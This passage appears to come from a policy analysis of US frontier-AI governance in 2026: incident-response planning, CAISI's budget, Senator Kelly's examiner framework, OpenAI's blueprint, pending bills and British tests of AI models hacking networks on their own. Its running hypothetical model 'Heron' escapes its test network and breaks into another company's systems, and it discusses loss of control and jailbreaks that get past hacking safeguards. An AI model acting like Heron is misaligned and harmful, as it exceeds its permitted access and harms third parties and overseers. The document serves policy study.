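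The plan then needs severity levels, so that the officials on duty know whom to alert. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which deals mainly with personal data, rates an incident as medium if it exposes information about one to nine people to an unauthorised AI system. It gives the response team four hours to assess and contain the incident. The numbers make the scale easy to use under pressure, and a national-security scale could be almost as simple. The lowest level might cover a model that leaves its test network but enters nobody else's, and the next a model that enters another company's systems, as Heron did. The highest might cover damage to a hospital or power grid, or a model that its developer cannot stop. Rosen and Covino propose an emergency council that would assemble when an incident crossed a severity threshold, but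 they do not set the thresholds.

Someone also has to answer Larkfield's call. Neither paper designates a duty officer, even though the federal oil-spill plan has a hotline for reporting spills. The officer would need a security clearance, current phone numbers for the developers and agencies, and permission to call an emergency meeting, even on a weekend.

The officer's legal authority is harder to arrange. Larkfield can shut Heron down itself, but it may hesitate if thousands of customers depend on it. In-Q-Tel recommends that every organisation write a short-term containment plan before deploying an AI system, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. CISA can order civilian agencies to stop using a product, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a flawed remote-access system. It could order them to disconnect Heron too, but it has no such power over Larkfield or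 a private hospital. The plan would have to identify another law that allows officials to give private organisations that order, or state that none exists.

Exercises would expose such gaps before a real emergency. CISA held one on AI in June 2024 with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and officials from four allied countries, and another that September. They led to a January 2025 guide on how companies can voluntarily share information with CISA. A drill based on Heron might reveal that no one at Larkfield has the clearance to hear what the NSA knows about the company Heron broke into.

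### What has happened since the Action Plan

The White House asked for parts of such a system in July 2025. The text of its AI Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, contains three actions on incident response and a related one on sharing threat information:

| Action | Responsible agencies | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Workshop in May 2026 |
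| Revise CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks to cover AI | No lead agency given | Not complete in November 2025 |
| Encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | Defense, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence's office | Trump ordered a clearinghouse under the Treasury in June 2026 |
| Set up a centre where infrastructure operators share information on AI threats | Homeland Security | Not complete in November 2025 |

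The workshop suggests that the work was still at an early stage. Ten months after the Action Plan, Raunak and Cihon (2026), staff of NIST and CAISI, described their task in the talk *AI Incident Management* as "sketching the problem space". It is unclear whether CISA has since finished revising its playbooks or Homeland Security has opened the information-sharing centre. Even if they have, none of the four actions calls for a reporting deadline, a severity scale, a duty officer or new legal authority.

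Coordination has advanced further. Trump's Super Intelligence Force resembles the permanent group that Egan and colleagues proposed, but their group would focus on national-security risks and include many more agencies. Trump's force has four members, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

### Money and people

CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An April 2026 letter to congressional appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), puts that in context: NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI. Almost everyone who has studied CAISI's budget thinks it is too small:

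| Budget or proposal | Annual amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | FedScoop |
| House bill to establish CAISI in law | $20 million | FedScoop |
| CNAS proposal | $59.2 million | Egan and colleagues |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal | At least $84 million | Rosen and Covino |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, fiscal year 2026 | $88 million | Egan and colleagues |
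| Estimate by the House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | About $100 million | FedScoop |

Egan and colleagues would employ 100 people at $342,000 each, which covers a salary of $190,000 plus benefits and overheads. Contracts, grants, events and travel would cost another $20 million, and computing power $5 million. At that cost per person, CAISI's present budget would pay for 29 people and leave almost nothing for computers. Their staffing plan has ten specialists each in cybersecurity, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models, but none specifically for chemical or nuclear weapons. Rosen and Covino's figure may be larger partly because they also want CAISI to test for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research.

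Egan and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget about every 16 minutes. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the government does not need to match this spending, but it does have to compete for the same people. The best-paid job under NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered its evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI needs more resources and that he hopes to recruit experts for limited "tours of duty".

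Congress has been slow to act on this agreement. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill in June. He had offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet tell exactly what CAISI would need.

CAISI has some problems that money would not solve. The administration hired and dismissed a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of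 its senior officials would transfer there, which would remove experienced staff from a very small office.

The Congressional Research Service raised doubts about funding for two parts of Executive Order 14409. One is the Treasury's clearinghouse, for which the department did not specifically request money in the 2027 budget. The other is the cybersecurity tools that Trump told CISA to extend to states and local authorities. The administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $707 million, according to MeriTalk, when the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The White House budget office said the cut would return CISA to its core mission, but the cut would be hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on CISA to help thousands of utilities and hospitals in an emergency.

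The government is trying to fill some of the gaps with temporary staff. Executive Order 14409 required its personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme for technologists, by August 2026. In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon, an organisation that places experts in government, announced a fellowship to move AI specialists into federal offices quickly. NSPM-11 provides for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of leading outside experts, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A month earlier, Rosen and Covino had proposed a similar corps of experts who already have clearances and whom the government could call up in a crisis.

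A reserve is a cheap way to get rare skills, but many of the best candidates work for frontier developers. If Heron caused an emergency, Larkfield's engineers would understand it best, but they would have a financial interest in the findings and would already be busy with the company's response. Engineers at rival companies would have the opposite interest. The government would still need enough permanent staff to judge the advice it received.

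### Expertise without authority

Supporters of binding rules can accept all these proposals and still expect them to change little. A well-funded CAISI could warn the president that Heron is dangerous, and Larkfield could release it anyway. The old cyber review board had capable members, but it could not make telephone companies answer its questions. Supporters also worry that binding rules may be delayed for a very long time if they have to wait until the government is ready. A year after Egan and colleagues asked for a sixfold increase, CAISI still had $10 million.

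Supporters reply that authority without expertise also works badly. Officials who can block a release but cannot evaluate a model will either delay harmless products or approve dangerous ones on the developer's word. Expertise also makes existing powers more useful. When the administration wanted Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, it found a power in export-control law, but judging whether the models justified using that power was harder.

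Congress can also move quickly in an emergency. Egan and colleagues point out that in March 2020 it negotiated and passed the CARES Act, the main Covid relief law, in little more than a week. But that law mostly distributed money, which is easier to agree on than new powers over some of the country's largest companies, and it passed when the emergency was already obvious.

Their plan for compulsory reporting and testing is a better answer, but it is incomplete because they do not specify what would show that voluntary measures had proved inadequate, which is when the plan would take effect. Congress could define that trigger in law. For example, the requirement might begin when a major developer refuses a test, or when officials learn of a serious incident from the press before the company tells them. Companies that cooperated would lose little, and the government would not have to seek new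 powers during a crisis. But Congress would have to pass the law while the government was still building its expertise.

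## The case for binding federal requirements

Developers currently decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how much protection they need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The policies set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and needs new safeguards. Because each company writes its own thresholds, it can also change them. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

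Competition is the main reason to want a law. A developer that holds a model back until its safeguards are ready may lose customers to one that doesn't. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that companies may feel pushed to release a model that crosses their own risk limits because a rival, perhaps in China, may soon release a similar one anyway. A federal requirement would bind all American developers at once, so complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to another, though it would not remove the pressure from China.

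Voluntary testing is also least reliable where it matters most, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline the test. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders that when openness is voluntary, the companies decide how open to be. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits.

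Congress can deal with many misuses of AI by waiting for harm and punishing whoever caused it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that identity fraud, for instance, is already illegal, and confined its proposal for preemptive rules to the most sophisticated systems. But lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of its assets, and a biological attack could cost far more than any developer could pay.

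Showing that companies' present safeguards are inadequate is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. These scores measure what companies have promised, and a company's actual safeguards may be better or worse than its policy suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more documents would not resolve this uncertainty, and that independent auditors need access to information that companies keep private.

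### Senator Kelly's framework

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants to put federal examiners inside frontier AI companies. He announced the plan on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and set it out in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Its other two parts are a hazard scale and liability for companies that supply AI for defence.

Kelly bases the scale on two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, mainly by how far an accident's harm could spread: beyond the site, across the site, or only near the accident. Laboratories that handle germs use four biosafety levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* explains that level 1 is for agents that do not make healthy adults ill, while level 4 is for those that spread through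 the air, threaten life and have no known treatment.

NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set the AI levels and the safeguards each one requires. They would have six months to publish the scale and a plan for implementing it. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developer cannot stop or correct. Kelly also wants the agencies to test the scale against real incidents to see whether a model that later caused trouble would have been rated high.

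The scale would identify a danger that Executive Order 14409 misses. The version of Larkfield's Heron that was poor at hacking but could help make a nerve agent would presumably get a high rating, because the scale covers chemical weapons. Kelly does not explain how to combine ratings when a model is harmless in two areas and dangerous in a third. The safest rule would be to use the rating from the most dangerous area.

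Kelly also leaves out a model's benefits. A report on risk tiers from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) recommends considering them once the model's potential harms are clear. Considering benefits matters most for hacking, because defenders need that skill too.

The examiners would work at every company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to its buildings and models. They would check safeguards while a model is being built, and test whether those safeguards match its hazard level and protect it from theft and misuse. Kelly limits them to national security, so they could not interfere with business decisions or what a model may say. Because they would be on site, they could also see the internal models that testing before release misses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, according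 to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

However, Kelly does not specify what an examiner could do about a bad safeguard. He wants examiners to "identify and address" risks, which could mean anything from writing a company a memo to ordering it to stop. Bank supervision, one of his models, shows why this matters. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had found many of its problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

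The liability part is narrower than the rest, covering only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to assess and independently test their systems before use, and tell the government about known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented a system could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm.

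Kelly objects that a legal protection written for ordinary military equipment can shield AI companies even from liability for risks they should have foreseen. He seems to mean the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. It protects a supplier whose product met the government's reasonably precise specifications, if the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. A company already loses this protection if it hides a known danger, but may keep it if it never looked for the danger. Kelly's rule on recklessness would make it riskier for companies not to look for dangers.

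Larkfield would face none of this if Heron, on sale to ordinary businesses, broke into another company's servers. Kelly proposes no specific penalty for commercial developers, even those that ignore their examiners.

### How far the nuclear and biological comparison holds

The comparison works well for the general idea of matching safeguards to danger and checking them before an accident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* makes a similar comparison, classifying frontier AI development as "security-critical" along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky life sciences research. The comparison also works for guarding a model before release, when few people need direct access to its weights, just as few need to enter a vault.

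American biosafety rules are less strict than Kelly suggests, because the manual that defines the four levels is only guidance. Federal law tightly controls a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, and government grants often require laboratories to follow the manual, but a privately funded laboratory working with an unlisted germ faces few federal rules. Unless Congress makes it binding, an AI scale could also become advice that most companies follow but one ignores.

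A bigger difficulty is measuring how hazardous a model is. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the weight largely determines the hazard category of the building that holds it. There is no such simple measure for a model, whose abilities change with its tools and training. Biologists rating a familiar germ can also draw on past outbreaks, but every new frontier model is partly unfamiliar. Laboratories handle some poorly understood relatives of level 4 germs at level 4 until enough evidence supports a lower rating. A similar rule for AI would start each unusually capable model at a high level. This would be safe, but expensive for developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

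Theft is also harder to notice. A nuclear site can check its inventory for missing material, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Germs are a better comparison because a thief can grow more from a stolen sample.

Finally, nuclear and biological safeguards mostly keep people away from the material, whereas a developer makes money by letting millions of people use its model. Safeguards on a released model have to block some requests and allow others while users look for ways around them. The danger from a model also changes faster than the danger from plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years. A model that can hack software becomes less dangerous as engineers fix the flaws it can find. AI hazard ratings would therefore need expiry dates, so that companies would not have to keep expensive safeguards that were no longer needed.

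### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI also wants a federal law, but one that leaves the final decision on release with the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards, and could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

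Suppose CAISI found that Heron could take over a controller used by hundreds of water utilities, and advised Larkfield to wait for a repair. Larkfield could publish the finding with a short explanation of why it disagreed, and release Heron the same day. OpenAI is counting on public pressure to stop a company from doing this. But that pressure would be weaker unless Larkfield published details that would also help attackers.

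The blueprint also proposes duties that do not depend on CAISI. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety policies, report serious incidents, protect unreleased weights and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI took many of these from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the rules, without specifying any, and opposes blanket protection from liability. It also wants periodic outside assessments of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

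OpenAI proposes starting mandatory evaluations only when CAISI has enough staff and expertise. If CAISI then missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. These provisions are reasonable because an understaffed office could otherwise hold up the whole industry by doing nothing. But they would also let Congress pass the requirement and then make it meaningless by underfunding CAISI.

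In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) objects to the evaluator's lack of power and points out that agreed tests do not yet exist. Khan also warns that the federal law could override state laws before its own safeguards work. OpenAI's proposal would override state rules on frontier safety once the federal framework is "in place", which could mean when Congress passes it or when CAISI starts testing. Congress could avoid a gap in protection by keeping state laws in force until the first federal evaluations.

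OpenAI seemed to go further in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A gate could require a model to pass the evaluation or only to undergo it.

### Transparency duties

CSET's proposal is the lightest of the three. Companies would disclose information voluntarily at first, with legislation to follow if they did not. Each frontier company would publish the document describing how its models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether it follows its own safety policy. It would also disclose who has access to its most powerful capabilities. CSET is particularly concerned about capabilities in hacking and military strategy, which could help a few people gain power over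 others. Disclosing who has access would also reveal some of what the White House now keeps secret about early access to models.

More sensitive information, such as incident reports, could go to CAISI or the export-control bureau. CSET also wants a secure line for employees to report a company that breaks its commitments or threatens national security. The law would protect them from retaliation and might pay them, since reporting an employer can end a career. Outside researchers who test models would also get legal protection, because a company can currently suspend their accounts or threaten to sue.

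Congress could impose these duties soon because they don't require an agreed test of danger. But a company could honestly publish a bad safety policy, follow it, and still meet every requirement.

| | Kelly's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | CSET's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of the most advanced models; defence suppliers for liability | Developers of the most capable models; large developers for audits | Frontier AI companies |
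| What triggers a duty | The model's hazard level | A planned public release, an incident, or the yearly audit | Being a frontier company, if voluntary disclosure falls short |
| Who checks | Federal examiners inside the company | CAISI, private auditors and certified assessors | The public, outside researchers, employees and a federal office |
| What penalty follows | Civil liability and penalties for defence suppliers; none specified for others | Unspecified "enforceable consequences"; none for releasing against CAISI's advice | None specified |

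None of the three clearly gives an official the power to stop a dangerous release.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier-model bills as of 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

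| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
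| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act draft most resembles Kelly's framework but goes well beyond it. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so Larkfield might have to pay for Heron's break-in. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. As Hashim and colleagues point out, CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for a developer that releases a model every three months to release six.

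These bills differ greatly from the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would override state AI laws for three years, give CAISI $100 million a year through 2029, let it license private verifiers, and end its powers three years after the law passed, Roll Call reported. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 24 hours under the incident regime described earlier.

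Rep. Trahan followed in July with the first version of the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety policy and undergo an annual audit, according to a summary from her office (2026). Her revised bill adds a power to block models and would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The Senate tried to reach a deal on AI safety before the November elections. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. They were considering a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would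 let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. But by 16 September the chance to act before the elections had almost gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for a law, including a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In November, members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

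Several other bills would each deal with part of the problem:

- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require Energy Department testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
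- A House bill from July would create a programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate AI for nuclear risks, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026).

An older Senate proposal would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department to write a "take-home test" that developers could run on their own models, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office.

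Congress has also taken smaller steps through the annual defence bill. The 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Defense Department to create a committee to study the likely course of advanced AI and propose a policy for adopting it and managing its risks. That is a form of planning, but it covers the department's own use of AI, puts no duty on developers, and came three months before the White House's request.

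None of these measures enacts the March recommendation. The three main bills would provide technical capacity and legal power, but Hashim and colleagues describe them as focused on regulating developers rather than on emergency plans by the national-security agencies. The bills also conflict with the White House's advice in March against a new rulemaking body for AI.

The closest match is the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, from Kelly and the Republican senator Todd Young. It would direct the NSA to write security guidance to protect American AI from foreign adversaries, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Sen. Kelly's office. Sen. Young's office adds that this "playbook" would include contingency plans. The bill therefore names an agency and requires a plan, but the plan would cover attacks on AI systems, not an attacker who uses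 Heron against a water plant. Congress could fill the gap with a short addition to any of the larger bills, requiring named agencies to write plans for specified dangers by a deadline.

### Would binding rules slow innovation?

Binding federal requirements would almost certainly delay the release of at least some models. A company that has to wait for approval loses sales, and hospitals and engineers get useful tools later. The MONITOR Act would probably cause the most delay, because every advanced model would need approval even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

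Third Way's *Check Before Launch* replies that unpredictable government decisions slow innovation too. In the summer of 2026, officials made Anthropic suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay another, without a public rule that either company could have planned around. This is a good argument for replacing improvised decisions with a clear law, but it does not show that such a law would slow innovation less than leaving companies alone. After that summer, however, the government no longer seems likely to leave them alone.

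Kelly's examiners might save some time, because they would already know a model by the time its developer was ready to release it. A reviewer who first sees Heron on 1 April has to learn about it from scratch in 30 days, while one who has worked at Larkfield since January could use April to work through any remaining doubts.

Companies would also save money by following one set of rules instead of several. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law would help industry and consumers only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that states should keep their full powers until Congress has put a strong federal system into effect. Congress could reconcile the two positions by promising companies a single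 set of rules that would replace state laws only once the federal rules work.

### Are the tests good enough?

A test used to decide whether a company may sell its model has to be more reliable than one used only to inform officials. A false alarm could keep a harmless model off the market, and a dangerous model that passed would be sold with the government's approval, so customers might trust it more than they should. A developer could also challenge a decision in court, and the agency might lose if it had relied on a weak test.

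Supporters of a law can rightly point out that companies already use imperfect tests to decide what to release, and have a financial interest in the result. But a mistake in an official test could affect the whole industry, not just one company's models. It would be better to begin with duties that depend less on testing, such as reporting incidents, securing weights and admitting examiners. A worrying test result could then trigger a closer look instead of an automatic ban. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act draft would still be available for a model that had clearly proved dangerous.

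### Would large firms capture the rules?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a small competitor cannot, and they may persuade Congress to require what they already do. OpenAI's blueprint raises this concern because OpenAI would have to follow the rules it proposes and already publishes a safety policy. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. The first FRONTIER Act set its thresholds by computing power, revenue and spending, and let an official raise them. But a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply by learning from a larger company's work, so an exemption based only on size would eventually miss one.

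Inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they inspect. Examiners inside an AI company would depend on its engineers for explanations, and might hope to work there later for much higher pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant. Congress could set a similar limit for AI examiners and require a waiting period before they join a developer.

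Private verifiers are riskier if developers choose and pay them, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the risky securities they sold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's August 2026 blueprint would therefore start with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once there is a market that can resist this pressure. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on outside verifiers from the start, so the government would not have to hire as many scarce experts. Congress could still have the regulator assign a verifier to each company, so that Larkfield could not choose the one most likely to approve Heron.

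## What plans could do about cyberattacks and codebreaking

Hacking is the danger from frontier models that federal agencies have planned for most and that testers can measure best. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest practice network it had built. They did it without human help in every run they finished.

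### How good the models are

AISI measures hacking with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path, because the designers wanted to find out whether a model could discover a route that nobody had planted. They also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

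The table shows how quickly the results changed. The figures for Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended network) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* |
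| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Constantin |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The cost matters as much as the success rate because criminal gangs now have to choose their targets, since skilled hackers are scarce. At these prices, a gang could afford to try hundreds.

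However, the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test therefore shows roughly what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model, or after getting past its safeguards. Those safeguards have improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeds, and an attacker can ask again, though OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI also planned to restrict Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts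 customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The lack of defenders may matter more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, reports an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as its predecessor's 51%. If evasion remains this hard, a company that watches its network closely has a much better chance than Zero Energy did. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that it broke into a hardened network every time. The targets differed, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the gap. Neither result is very reassuring for a small water utility, which probably has weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring its network at night.

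AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the next model succeeded every time. This is the most awkward result for planners, because a plan that relies on seeing abilities rise gradually could miss the moment to act. The tests also become too easy quickly. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for a lot longer. The NSA's classified benchmark will have the same problem, so the agency will need to keep building harder tests even when there is no new model to test.

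### Early access for defenders

In June, intelligence agencies jointly warned that they expected AI-powered attacks on advanced systems within months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning that mentioned hospitals and water plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

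The main response so far is to give defenders the models first. Suppose a power company gets Heron, Larkfield's imaginary model, two months before the public. Its engineers use Heron to search their systems for flaws. They fix the flaws in software they wrote and report those in other software to its makers. When Heron goes on sale, an attacker who runs the same search should find fewer flaws.

The second kind of flaw is harder to fix because the power company cannot repair software it did not write. Rosen and Covino therefore argue that restricted releases, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos, help defenders only if agencies share information fast enough for flaws to be patched in time. In May, they estimated that Chinese developers were seven to eight months behind American ones. By that estimate, China would have a model like Mythos by about the end of 2026, however carefully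 Anthropic controlled its own.

Rosen and Covino also propose that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up an exchange in which model developers and cloud companies help each other detect and stop AI agents that are carrying out attacks. This would help in cases that early access misses. For example, a cloud company might notice that a customer's machines are probing thousands of networks, while only the developer can see what the customer is asking the model to do.

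### The clearinghouse

An AI cybersecurity clearinghouse could handle the flaws that early users find. Section 2 of Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form one in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The deadline was 2 July 2026, and it is unclear whether the Treasury met it.

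If three trusted partners all planned to use Heron to examine the same water-plant controller, the clearinghouse would first coordinate their searches so that they did not duplicate work or crash a controller in use. When one partner reported a flaw, the clearinghouse's staff would check that it was real. This step has become important because AI tools also produce many convincing but worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a small program built into billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026, partly because they were receiving so many worthless ones.

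Next, the clearinghouse would decide how urgent the repair is. A flaw in a controller at hundreds of water plants should come before one in a program that few people use, even if the second flaw is technically worse. Finally, the clearinghouse would work with the manufacturer on a patch and help get it to the plants.

The Treasury is a strange choice to run the clearinghouse. It knows the banks well, but CISA has far more experience with software flaws and deals with every kind of infrastructure. The clearinghouse also has no power to make a manufacturer write a patch or a utility install one. If it works, it will hold a list of serious unpatched flaws, which would be one of the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal.

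### Orders for agencies, offers for everyone else

Trump could set firmer requirements for the government's own systems. He gave the Department of War and the committee that sets policy for national-security systems 30 days to prioritise defending those systems. He gave CISA the same deadline to issue binding directives to civilian agencies.

Such directives can work well because they set a deadline and require agencies to report their progress. Under a 2021 directive, CISA keeps a public list of flaws that hackers are already exploiting, and it usually gave agencies two weeks to fix each new one. That may now be too long, because a model that can break into a network in an afternoon leaves little time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. CISA could reasonably require faster repairs for internet-facing systems and accept slower ones elsewhere.

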